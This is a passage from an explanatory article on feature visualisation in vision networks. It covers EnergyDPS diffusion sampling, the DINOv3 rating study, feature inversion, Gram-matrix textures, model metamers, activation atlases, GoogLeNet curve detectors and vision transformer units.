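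q(x) ∝ exp(−½‖x‖² + 3x₁) ∝ exp(−½(x₁ − 3)² − ½(x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀₀²))

The first number now has a mean of 3, the other 9,999 still have a mean of 0, and all have a standard deviation of 1. The mode is (3, 0, 0, …, 0), which has length 3. A typical sample has a length of about √(10,000 + 9), or 100, because thousands of small random values add up. The mode and a typical sample both have an activation of about 3.

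Zhou and colleagues prove that a sample from a normal distribution in d dimensions has at most an exp(−9d/64) chance of landing within ½√d of the mode. With the 10,000 dimensions here, the chance of landing within 50 of the mode is below 10⁻⁶¹⁰. The mode has the highest probability density, but so little volume surrounds it that samples almost never fall near it. If a sample's numbers described the details of a photograph, the mode would be a blank picture with one faint pattern.

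Zhou and colleagues treat this as a defect of activation maximisation, since the picture represents neither natural images nor the typical images that activate a feature. In this example, however, the mode is better for finding out what the unit measures, because it shows that only the first number matters. In a typical sample, 13 or 14 of the other numbers exceed 3 by chance, so a viewer would have to compare many samples to pick out the first one. Averaging 100 samples would shrink the random values to about 0.1, so the 3 would stand out.

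### EnergyDPS

Zhou and colleagues approximate the tilted distribution with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Their program, EnergyDPS, starts from pure noise x_N and works down to a finished picture x₀. At noise level i, it does the following:

1. Run the diffusion model on the noisy picture xᵢ. Its output u estimates the gradient of log pᵢ(xᵢ), the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable.
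2. Estimate the clean picture as x̂₀ = (xᵢ + (1 − ᾱᵢ)u) / √ᾱᵢ, where ᾱᵢ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases.
3. Combine xᵢ and x̂₀ and add a little fresh noise. This is the ordinary diffusion step to the next lower noise level.
4. Run x̂₀ through the vision network to get the activation s(x̂₀), and back-propagate through both networks to xᵢ.
5. Add ζᵢβ times this gradient to the result of step 3, where ζᵢ is a step size.

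The last two steps push the emerging picture towards a higher activation at each iteration, where the program would otherwise produce only a natural-looking picture. The vision network receives only the estimated clean picture, because it was not trained on noise. The method needs no extra training for each feature, which matters when a network has thousands of them.

Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal version draws exactly from q. In that version, the correction at each level is the gradient of

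log (average of exp(βs(x₀)) over all clean pictures x₀ that could lie behind xᵢ)

EnergyDPS replaces this average with the activation of the single estimate x̂₀. Suppose a noisy picture is equally likely to become either a court with a ball (activation 5) or a sky (activation 0). With β = 1, the exact term is log((e⁵ + 1)/2), or about 4.3. The estimate x̂₀ would blend both pictures and might barely activate the feature. *Noise Conditional Variational Score Distillation* (2025) describes errors from such single-point estimates as irreducible.

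Evidence also suggests that diffusion posterior sampling, the procedure behind EnergyDPS, behaves more like a search for a mode than like sampling. In *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used it to restore photographs that had lost most of their resolution. Across 50 restorations, pixel values had an average standard deviation of 0.045, compared with 0.394 for a model trained for the task. A low-resolution photograph restricts the result much more than a feature's activation does, so EnergyDPS may produce more variety. Still, the result casts doubt on the claim that EnergyDPS's pictures are typical samples from q.

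The settings make the program differ further from the formula. Zhou and colleagues stop pushing for higher activation whenever it exceeds a preset cap. They also define s as 0.3 times the feature's highest activation in the picture plus 0.7 times its average positive activation, because using the maximum alone was less stable and tended to produce repeated textures.

### The rating study on DINOv3

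Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision network that produces general-purpose descriptions of images instead of class labels. They trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers and chose 100 features at random from those with high activation. For each feature, they compared EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer and with MACO, which holds the strength of each spatial frequency in the image constant. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations, averaging 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer.

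Four people and two AI models saw four pictures per feature and method, without knowing which method had produced them. The raters described what the pictures had in common and scored how clearly they could see it. A score of 1 meant that no shared concept was visible, and 4 that it was very clear. The published human averages are 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but the individual scores vary a great deal:

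| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

The published averages match only the first three people. With all four, the averages are 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79, which keeps EnergyDPS in the lead but puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer. The size of EnergyDPS's lead over MACO depends heavily on person 3, and the two methods were almost equal for person 1. Zhou and colleagues call this a pilot study.

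The MACO results are also in doubt because the rating study may not have tested the published method. Zhou and colleagues expand the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describe a method that changes pixels directly, whereas the MACO of Fel and colleagues adjusts only the phases of the waves. If the program in the rating study worked as they describe, it was a different method.

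More importantly, the raters judged only whether four pictures clearly shared a concept, so their scores don't show whether the feature responds to that concept. Four clear pictures of dogs would score highly even if the feature responded only to their fur. The matched activations guarantee that the pictures activate the feature, but not that their most visible common element is the reason. Raters also agreed slightly more in their descriptions of EnergyDPS pictures, but this agreement has the same limitation.

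DiffExplainer's low scores are consistent with a limitation of prompts that Zhou and colleagues derive. Searching over prompts can reach only the distributions that the text-to-image model produces for some prompt. If none of these is close to q, the result must differ more from natural images than q does at the same mean activation. Features that respond to a particular mesh or curve may be hard to visualise through text. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, DiffExplainer's images often showed different subjects from the photographs that activated the feature most.

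*DEXTER* (2025) restricts the search even more by optimising prompts made of real words to raise the activation of chosen neurons. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on a single DINOv3 feature, it reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. They describe the optimisation as unstable in their setting.

### Adding a text or class target

Some methods raise a feature's activation and an outside target together. In one experiment, Pennisi and colleagues optimised prompts for a hidden feature and a class score at the same time, because one feature can contribute to several classes and they wanted to know its role in a particular one. In the notation above, an outside score f(x) with weight η changes the distribution to

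q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x) + ηf(x))

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect with a caption describing a great white shark underwater. Their f was CLIP's score for how well a picture matches the caption. They compared four pictures with similar activations of one DINOv3 feature:

| Match with the caption | Activation of the feature |
|---|---|
| 4.2 | 16.8 |
| 10.1 | 16.7 |
| 31.3 | 17.7 |
| 40.8 | 16.1 |

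The match to the caption became almost ten times as strong and the content of the pictures changed greatly, but the activation barely moved. When a reference photograph replaced the caption, the pictures increasingly turned into copies of the photograph, again with similar activations.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a tennis ball and a shark activate a feature equally, but the ball is ten times as common in natural images. If the caption adds 4 to the exponent for the shark, it multiplies the shark's probability by e⁴, or about 55. The shark would then be more than five times as likely as the ball, even though the feature doesn't distinguish between them.

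This is a good reason to leave out class scores when studying what an inner layer responds to. A class score can determine the subject of the picture without visibly changing the layer's activation, so its influence can't be detected from the activation. In the images that blbadger made by adding a class gradient to a layer objective, a recognisable object may be there only because of the class score. Zhou and colleagues accept added targets for questions about the task itself, such as which features a classifier uses for a given label. Their experiment with the caption covers one feature, so it shows that such a shift is possible, not how often it occurs.

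In the formula, adding ηf(x) is equivalent to replacing the prior p(x) with p(x) exp(ηf(x)). A generator biased towards certain subjects can therefore determine what appears in the picture, just as a caption can.

### Realism and interpretability

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the choice of generator matters by replacing their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces. The average score on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which they take as evidence that a narrow prior distorts the explanations. But the face model still scored higher than MACO (0.42), even though it is poorly suited to features from a network that handles all kinds of photographs. Realistic images evidently score well on QualiCLIP whether or not they show what the feature responds to.

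The generator only partly keeps EnergyDPS pictures natural. As activation rises, they become much less like its usual output. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues compared 2,000 EnergyDPS pictures with pictures from the same diffusion model without the push towards higher activation. They used KID, which measures the distance between two collections of images. Two collections made without the push were 0.32 apart. The distance was 29.7 at a mean activation of 6.2, and 64.7 at 16.2, which is about the level in the rating study.

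Zhou and colleagues distinguish realism from interpretability. They use natural images as the reference because people can inspect them and because DINOv3 works on natural images, but they acknowledge that this choice may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. A generator works well for showing which ordinary scenes activate a feature, but not for revealing faint patterns like those in adversarial examples.

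*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses a generated picture only as the starting point. To visualise a sparse feature inside Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, it strengthens the feature while the model generates a picture. It then optimises the compressed form of that picture for 100 steps, which takes about a minute per feature. Because there is still no accepted measure of interpretability, it compares the results by eye with dataset examples and with pictures generated by strengthening the feature.

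## Matching a layer's activations instead of raising them

DeepDream raises a layer's activations without any target. Feature inversion sets one: the activations a₀ that a particular photograph produced. The program searches for another picture x with nearly the same activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi minimise

C × ‖a(x) − a₀‖² / ‖a₀‖² + R(x)

where R collects penalties on large pixel values and total variation, and C sets how much the match counts against them. Maximisation shows what a layer responds to most strongly. Inversion shows how much of the photograph one can recover from the layer's activations.

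The gradient again adds up the changes that would raise each neuron, but with different weights. Leaving out the penalties and a constant factor, each step changes the picture by

Σ (a₀ᵢ − aᵢ) · ∂aᵢ/∂x

A neuron's weight is positive when its activation is below the target and negative when it is above. The weights shrink to zero as the activations approach their targets, which prevents the runaway growth seen in DeepDream.

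Suppose a layer has a single neuron that averages two pixels. A photograph with pixels (0.9, 0.1) gives a target activation of 0.5. If the search starts from noise at (0.2, 0.4), the average is 0.3. Both pixels have the same gradient, so they rise together to (0.4, 0.6), where the activation matches the target. The second pixel is still brighter than the first, as in the noise, although the first was brighter in the photograph. The layer discards the difference between the pixels, so the search cannot recover it. A smoothness penalty would pull the result towards (0.5, 0.5), which looks cleaner but contains no more information about the photograph.

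### What is lost with depth

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted layers throughout three ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-M and the deeper VGG-VD. For a photograph of a red fox, the first few layers gave almost exact copies. The remaining convolutional layers preserved details of this particular fox but with increasing blur. The next layers, which output 4,096 numbers without separate positions, gave arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi were surprised that even the 1,000 class scores contained some details of the individual picture.

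A blurred reconstruction could also mean that the search had failed. To check this, they inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 photographs. With a large enough C, the mismatch stayed between 10% and 20% even in the deepest layers. With a suitable C for each layer, the network usually gave at least 80% of the reconstructions the same labels as their originals.

Reconstructing one photograph several times, each from different noise, shows what information a layer discards. In VGG-VD, when a spoonbill was reconstructed from a late convolutional layer, its legs were in slightly different positions each time. In reconstructions from one of the layers without spatial positions, the bird appeared in several copies and sizes, and a monkey's eye was about 20% too large. Reconstructions of an abstract painting from the late convolutional layers kept its general texture, but the corners, edges and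 coloured patches were in different places each time.

The settings complicate the comparison across layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi lowered C from 300 in the early layers to 1 in the deepest, which gave the penalties 300 times as much weight relative to the match in the deepest layers. Some of the softness in the images from those layers must come from the penalties. But a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would not produce a second bird, so the changes in layout are better evidence than the softness of what the deep layers lose.

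A layer with fewer outputs than the picture has colour values unavoidably loses some information about the picture. For small changes to a picture with 150,528 colour values, holding 1,000 class scores constant imposes at most 1,000 conditions, so the picture can still change in at least 149,528 independent directions.

How a network was trained also seems to affect what inversion recovers. Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo (2026), in *Hypersolid*, compared two ResNet-50 networks trained on unlabelled photographs. One used DINO, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph. The other used their own method, Hypersolid, which also pushes apart any two outputs that become almost identical. DINO's reconstructions were more realistic but repeated objects, with a boat in the sky and extra cats. Hypersolid's looked like paintings and kept a single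 boat in the sea, but gave it a red funnel that the original lacked. The researchers looked at only a few pictures, and hypothesise that Hypersolid may give many related pictures nearly the same output.

### Textures and the Gram matrix

Gatys and colleagues discard position deliberately in order to copy textures. Their method matches the Gram matrix of a layer instead of its activations. For channels c and d, the matrix entry is

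G(c, d) = Σₚ a_c(p) × a_d(p)

where the sum runs over all positions p. An entry is large when both channels respond strongly at the same places. Suppose a layer has one channel for edges and one for red, with four positions:

| Channel | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The edge channel's entry with itself is 9 + 1 = 10, the red channel's is 4 + 1 = 5, and the pair's entry is 3 × 2 = 6. Reversing the positions in both channels leaves all three numbers unchanged, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Reversing only the red channel lowers the pair's entry to 3. The Gram matrix therefore records that the strongest edge is red, but not where it is.

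The Gram matrix discards position whatever its size. The first layer of GoogLeNet has 64 channels, so its Gram matrix has 2,080 distinct entries, compared with 802,816 activations. Layer 4a has 512 channels, so its matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, more than the layer's 100,352 activations, but those entries don't record positions either. Arrangements within a receptive field do survive, since a single neuron can respond to an eye above a beak.

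To generate a texture, the program minimises the squared differences between the Gram matrices of the new picture and those of a sample, summed over several layers. Style transfer, also by Gatys and colleagues, combines this with feature inversion. The new picture has to match a photograph's activations in a deep layer and a painting's Gram matrices in shallower ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that style transfer needs no separate penalty for unnatural pictures, because the shallow layers supply realistic fine detail. This is a drawback for studying a deep layer, since the detail comes from other layers.

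Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, tested how well Gram matrices correspond to what people notice. They altered photographs so that the Gram matrix of one layer in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 changed along a chosen direction. Eight people looked at a fixed point while an original and an altered picture appeared in turn off to one side, followed by a repeat of one of them. They then said which picture had been repeated. A program adjusted the size of the change until it was just noticeable.

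People were least sensitive to changes in the first layer's Gram matrix. Because its scale differs from those of the later layers, Kamao and colleagues also compared the just-noticeable pictures directly with the originals. By four measures of image difference, the first-layer changes still had to be larger than the others for people to notice them. The researchers take this as a sign that the network's early processing matches human vision poorly. The test covered only three directions per layer, derived from 1,000 photographs, so people may be more sensitive to other changes in the first layer.

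### Metamers

In colour vision, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same to people. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* applied the idea to networks in 2019. A model metamer is a picture that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. If a network ignores the same differences as people, people should still recognise what the metamer shows.

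Feather, Leclerc and colleagues ran this test on a wide range of networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They started from noise and took 24,000 steps to reduce ‖a₀ − a(x)‖ / ‖a₀‖, with no penalty for unnatural pictures. Because noise leaves many neurons inactive, they let gradients pass through inactive neurons at the matched layer. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's more closely than those of random pairs of training images matched each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

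The photographs came from 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. People saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern, and chose a category. Guessing would give 6% correct answers. In an earlier laboratory test with the same task, people classified 89% of natural images correctly, and the online participants did at least as well. With metamers, the results depended on the layer and the training:

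| Networks | How well people recognised the metamers |
|---|---|
| Ten standard image networks | Well for early layers, close to guessing for the last ones |
| Four networks trained without labels | Sometimes better than standard for middle layers, close to guessing for the last ones |
| Two networks trained to rely less on texture | No better than standard |
| Five adversarially trained networks | Clearly better than standard, but worse than photographs for late layers |
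| AlexNet with blurring before it reduces resolution | Much better than standard for middle layers, little better for the last ones |

Many late-layer metamers look like noise to people, even though the network gives them the same label as the photograph. The labels match because each layer receives only the output of the layer before, so once the activations match at one layer, they match at every later layer too. By that layer, the network no longer distinguishes a photograph of a bear from something that looks like static. The network therefore has an invariance that people lack.

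Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted late layers of AlexNet, and their results show recognisable parts of animals. The main difference is the regulariser. In the two-pixel example, any difference that doesn't affect the layer's activations stays as it was in the starting noise, unless a penalty smooths it away. Feather and colleagues left out such penalties to avoid hiding these differences. When they added Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties for a standard AlexNet, recognition improved, but less than with adversarial training, and the activations tended to match less well. A clean reconstruction from a late layer therefore shows that a natural-looking fox is compatible with the activations, but a noisy image could be compatible with them too.

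Most of these invariances seem specific to one network. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, and across all the image networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly ones that people recognised too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) adds support for this. Metamers became easier to recognise when the program switched between several networks every few steps, so that the picture had to match all of them, while late-layer metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable.

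People might have such personal invariances too. Nobody can check, because the search needs access to all the activations, and we can't get that for a human brain. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and blurring both reduced the effect, so a system can recognise objects without having it to the same degree. Resistance to adversarial examples does not explain the improvement by itself, since among 25 adversarially trained networks, the metamers of the more resistant ones were not significantly more recognisable.

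A search from noise also finds only some of the pictures that a network responds to in the same way. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) looked for such pictures without using gradients. For late layers of a standard network, other networks classified its pictures far more accurately than they classified metamers, even though its pictures differed more from the original photograph. This comparison did not test human recognition, but it qualifies the conclusion drawn from metamers. Late layers respond similarly to photographs and some noise-like pictures, but their responses also stay similar after large changes that leave a picture recognisable.

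Networks also respond to differences that people miss, as adversarial examples show. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) studies the final output of CLIP, a list of 768 numbers scaled to length one. Human and AI-generated paintings tend to separate along the directions in which these outputs vary most. Asperti used gradients to alter AI-generated paintings so that their outputs moved along the main direction, while limiting the change to each colour value. One painting's output moved from 0.03 to 0.43, although no colour value changed by more than about 11 levels out of 255 and the alteration was almost invisible. Because the experiment moved one coordinate instead of matching a full set of activations, it shows what CLIP is sensitive to but does not show what its output preserves.

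### Activation atlases

An inversion target doesn't have to come from a single picture. Carter and colleagues introduced activation atlases in 2019, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, to give an overview of a layer by inverting averages over many pictures. Building an atlas takes five steps:

1. Run a large collection of pictures through the network and store the activations at one layer.
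2. Place each list of activations on a plane, so that similar lists lie close together.
3. Divide the plane into a grid.
4. Average the activations in each cell.
5. Invert each average and put the resulting picture in its cell.

Neighbouring cells then show related patterns, and viewers can see where one kind changes into another. But averaging can mislead. If half the pictures in a cell have activations of (4, 0) and half have (0, 4), the target is their average, (2, 2), which none of them produced. The inverted picture may then show a blend that never occurs in the collection.

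In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made atlases for UNI, a vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue. They added a final layer that assigns tissue or cancer types, and mostly used layer 14 of UNI's 24. On one dataset, they had compared all 24 layers and found little separation between tissues in the early layers and increasingly specialised, fragmented patterns in the late ones.

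Four pathologists labelled the pictures independently. The study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of pathologists and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For nine types of colorectal tissue, κ was 0.75 for real images and 0.58 for atlas pictures. It was only 0.31 for pictures that maximised a class score. Pictures that match activations from real tissue may therefore be easier to interpret than pictures that push a score as high as possible, although the two sets did not show the same things.

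For cancers, agreement on the atlas pictures depended heavily on the choice of types and on how finely the labels divided them:

| Cancers in the atlas | κ, adenocarcinomas as one label | κ, separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Five types | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Eight types | 0.30 | – |
| All eleven types | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Adenocarcinomas are cancers of gland-forming tissue, and those from different organs can look much alike. Agreement on real images also fell for the finer labels, so Gustav and colleagues conclude that the overlap in the atlases reflects real similarity between the cancers, not a fault of the method. That is plausible, but kappa complicates the comparison because chance agreement is high when one label is very common. If two labels have shares of 90% and 10%, chance agreement (Pₑ) is 0.82, and pathologists who agree on 90% of the pictures have a kappa of only 0.44. Merging the adenocarcinomas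 creates such a common label, which may account for part of the low values for eight and eleven types.

The atlases also show little about what the classifiers learned from the labels, because Gustav and colleagues kept UNI's weights fixed and trained only the added layer. Layer 14 was therefore the same in all four classifiers, and the differences between the atlases come from the tissue images and the layout on the plane. As with the DINOv3 ratings, high agreement does not establish that the network uses the pattern people saw.

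## What the images show from early layers to late ones

In GoogLeNet, the patterns become larger and more specific with depth. *Feature Visualization* describes the sequence as edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. With DeepDream, Mordvintsev and colleagues likewise got strokes and simple ornaments from lower layers, and complex features or whole objects from higher ones. The stages overlap, because most layers contain several kinds of channel.

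| Layer | Receptive field (pixels across) | Examples of what channels respond to |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 | Edges at one angle, contrasts between two colours |
| Second convolution | 11 | Edges with either side dark |
| Third convolution | 19 | Short lines (about a quarter of the channels), corners, tiny curves |
| 3a | 59 | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| 3b | 91 | Object boundaries, spirals, parted fur, crude heads |
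| 4a | 171 | Fur texture, rims of cups and pans |
| 4e | 427 | Two types of animal face, and also car bodies |
| 5a | 587 | Balls of several kinds |

### GoogLeNet, layer by layer

The first five layers, up to 3b, have 1,056 channels, few enough for researchers to sort by hand into families. A family is a group of channels that detect similar patterns, such as the same curve at different angles. To sort the channels, the researchers looked at optimised images, photographs that activated each channel, and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after. Some of the families are only convenient groupings.

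The weights show how one stage produces the next. Edge filters in the first layer usually come in pairs, with the weights of one the negatives of the other. If an edge gives the first filter a weighted sum of s, it gives the second −s. A channel in the second layer that adds their activations gets

max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|

so it responds equally whether the left or the right side of the edge is dark. An optimised image can show only one of these versions at any one place, although the channel responds to both.

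The third layer combines neighbouring edges into lines and tiny curves, and 3a combines those into longer curves and circles. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less expected family of channels in 3a, which respond where fine detail on one side gives way to smooth areas on the other. Layer 3b uses these channels, along with changes of colour and other cues, to detect the boundaries of objects. Unlike edge detectors, its boundary detectors respond to many kinds of change, largely regardless of direction, though the two are easy to confuse in a photograph.

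From 4a onwards, a single optimised image can easily mislead. Channel 143 of 4a produces a picture with two eyes under a downward curve, which looks like the top of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* tested this reading by optimising several images together and adding a term that rewards differences between them:

D = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs of different images a and b

Gₐ is the layer's Gram matrix for image a, which ignores positions. Some of the images had no eyes, and one had an upward curve, so the channel seems to respond mainly to fur. The photographs that activated it supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The extra term rewards variety, so it can also add unrelated details, including eyes.

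The same method produced images of several types of ball for channel 9 of 5a. For channel 55 of 4e it produced images of cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that a channel is not always the right unit to study.

### Checking the curve detectors by other means

Layer 3b contains ten channels that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Their optimised images show curves even when the program also rewards variety. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested whether the channels detect curves in ordinary pictures, mostly using channel 379.

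They first looked at photographs across the whole range of responses, including weighted sums below zero. Curves like the one in the optimised image produced the strongest responses, and curves that were too flat or slightly rotated produced weak ones. Straight lines gave sums near zero. Curves rotated by more than 45 degrees gave the most negative sums.

Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 image crops into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The groups separated clearly by activation. However, the channel is active for only about 11% of crops, usually weakly, and Cammarata had not noticed a curve in many of the weak cases. To judge how much these cases matter, the researchers multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 500 in one crop out of 1,000 adds 0.5 to the average, as much as an activation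 of 5 in a tenth of all crops. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's output.

That leaves 45% for everything else, which is a lot for a supposed curve detector. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that set the channel off. Attribution supports the first explanation in part. The weighted sum in 3b is

z = b + Σ wⱼaⱼ

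where aⱼ are activations in 3a, so each product wⱼaⱼ is exactly what one neuron contributes. Pictures made from these contributions revealed faint curves in many crops that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. They also showed that the channel responds to the curved outlines of clocks, which are common among its strongest examples, and not to clocks as such. This check is not entirely independent, because the researchers used feature visualisation to display the contributions.

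Drawn shapes avoid that problem. Cammarata and colleagues varied the angle and radius of simple curves and found that the channels' responses reached up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The channels tolerated changes in colour and a wide range of radii. They responded less to sharp angles than to curves, and the response rose as the researchers rounded the angles off. When the researchers rotated photographs, each channel's response peaked at its own angle, and the ten peaks together covered most of the circle. But barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

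*Curve Circuits* (2021) provides different evidence. It works out from GoogLeNet's weights how the network detects curves, then builds a small network by hand on the same principles. The handmade channels responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did, across a range of angles and radii. This would be hard to explain if the optimised images were misleading about what the channels compute.

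Neuroscientists use drawn shapes in the same way. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested a trained image classifier with 362 shapes from experiments on monkeys, without optimising any images. Some units in the middle of the network responded selectively to shape, like neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex.

### Animals, buildings and untrained networks

The many animals in ImageNet clearly influence the images GoogLeNet produces. In one photograph of clouds, Mordvintsev and colleagues found hybrids they named "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish". When they started from noise and used a version of GoogLeNet that an MIT laboratory had trained on its Places photographs, the pictures were full of buildings and arches instead. The noise contained neither animals nor buildings, so the difference must come mainly from the training photographs. The team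 chose which pictures to publish, though, and did not count how often each kind of object appeared.

The training data seem to affect some early channels too. The fur detectors in 3b probably exist because of the dogs in ImageNet. Curve detectors depend less on the subject matter. In their optimised images, small lines stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb, and Cammarata and colleagues saw the same lines in networks trained on Places365, a later version of the Places collection. They list several possible causes, such as spokes on wheels or a shortcut in how networks compute curves, but none is clearly better supported.

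A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any structure in its images must come from the architecture, the method or the pictures supplied to it. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) made an activation atlas for the last hidden layer of an untrained convolutional network. Photographs with similar colours were grouped together, and the grouping matched their labels to some extent, but the atlas pictures were unreadable. The paper concludes that readable atlas pictures depend on features learned from data.

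*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) seems to show the opposite. It used an untrained version of VGG to generate textures from samples, and some of the middle layers reproduced the originals well. The paper points out that if a visualisation also works on an untrained network, it reflects the architecture more than the training.

The two results are compatible because the texture program had a sample to copy. For example, a layer with arbitrary weights might have two outputs, a₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and a₂ = 3x₁ − x₂. A photograph with pixels (0.6, 0.2) gives activations of 1.0 and 1.6. No other pair of pixels does, so a search that matches both activations recovers the photograph even though the weights are arbitrary. A search that raises a₁ instead makes the second pixel grow twice as fast as the first, a pattern that reflects only the weights.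 A good reconstruction or texture is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned anything, but an animal face that grows from noise must come from the weights, unless an image generator supplied it.

An atlas also has targets, but each is the average of the activations from many pictures. If an untrained network groups pictures by colour alone, each average probably mixes unrelated objects.

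### Which part of a vision transformer gives readable images

A convolutional network forces its early neurons to respond to small regions. Vision transformers have no such restriction. ViT-B/16, a standard model, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and represents each with 768 numbers, which twelve blocks then update. Every block has two parts:

1. Attention computes three lists of numbers for each patch: a query, a key and a value. Each patch takes in the values of all patches, with more weight on those whose keys match its query.
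2. The feed-forward layer processes each patch separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth relative of max(0, a) called GELU to each, and compresses them to 768 again.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, tried to visualise both parts. They picked one entry i in the lists of numbers and maximised its sum over all patches,

J = Σ Aᵢ(p), summed over the patches p

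which is the transformer's version of the channel objective. They used a total variation penalty, random shifts of up to 32 pixels, random colour changes, and added noise that faded out over 400 steps.

Images produced from the queries, keys and values were mostly fine-grained noise and hardly differed between early and deep layers. The 3,072 expanded numbers in the feed-forward layer produced readable images. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the network packs so many features into 768 numbers that each number carries several, while the wider layer can keep them apart.

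Width may not be the only reason. Attention uses a query and a key only through their dot product. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a dot product of 3 + 2 = 5. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), whose dot product is also 2 + 3 = 5. The dot product therefore doesn't give any single entry of a query or key its own meaning, whereas GELU acts on each of the 3,072 numbers individually.

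*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* found clear progressions in two convolutional networks. In MobileNet, for instance, edges gave way to honeycombs and spirals, and then to fur and eyes. The paper's images for ViT-B/16 went from fine dots and stripes to larger arrangements by the fifth layer, but were more diffuse and harder to interpret. The paper attributes this to attention and suggests that larger models form more abstract features. Another possible explanation is that it visualised the 768 numbers that each layer outputs, which may be less readable than the 3,072 inside the feed-forward layer.

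### From patches to objects in transformers

Ghiasi and colleagues made images for 38 transformer models. The images for feed-forward units followed much the same sequence as in convolutional networks, from edges and textures to parts and then whole objects. Although every patch can influence every other from the first block, responses stayed local until near the end of the network. The image for one unit in layer 5 resembled gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, that unit was active on the pebbles but not on the lizard.

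In the last layer, by contrast, a unit that responds to shopping carts was about equally active all over the picture. To test whether this layer spreads information across patches, Ghiasi and colleagues applied the final classifier to single patches. The classifier normally takes only the CLS token as input, an extra list of numbers that the network processes alongside the patches. Without retraining, it correctly labelled an average of 75.8% of ImageNet pictures from a single patch, compared with 84.2% from the CLS token. Most patches in the last layer evidently contain information about the whole picture.

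The optimised images also had more detailed backgrounds than those from convolutional networks. This could have been an accident of the method, so the team checked it on photographs with either the object or its surroundings blanked out:

| Network | Whole picture | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 95.6% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 18.7% |

The figures measure how often the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The transformer made better use of the background but lost less accuracy without it. Rectangular boxes separated object from background, so the "object only" pictures still contained some background.

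Transformers trained with captions produced more abstract units. In CLIP, one unit's optimised image showed skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated it most included zombies and bloody weapons. Another unit's image showed a disco ball, and its photographs showed loudspeakers and a record player. Ghiasi and colleagues interpret these as units for death and music. A third unit's image showed a crowd, which alone would have suggested a unit for people, but its photographs contained many copies of all sorts of objects, so the unit seems to respond to repetition.

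*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers every layer more systematically. Its team trained sparse autoencoders on three transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns without labels or captions), and one trained with class labels. They annotated about 6,600 features by hand, using the photographs and patches that activated each feature most, because they considered optimised images less informative for transformers.

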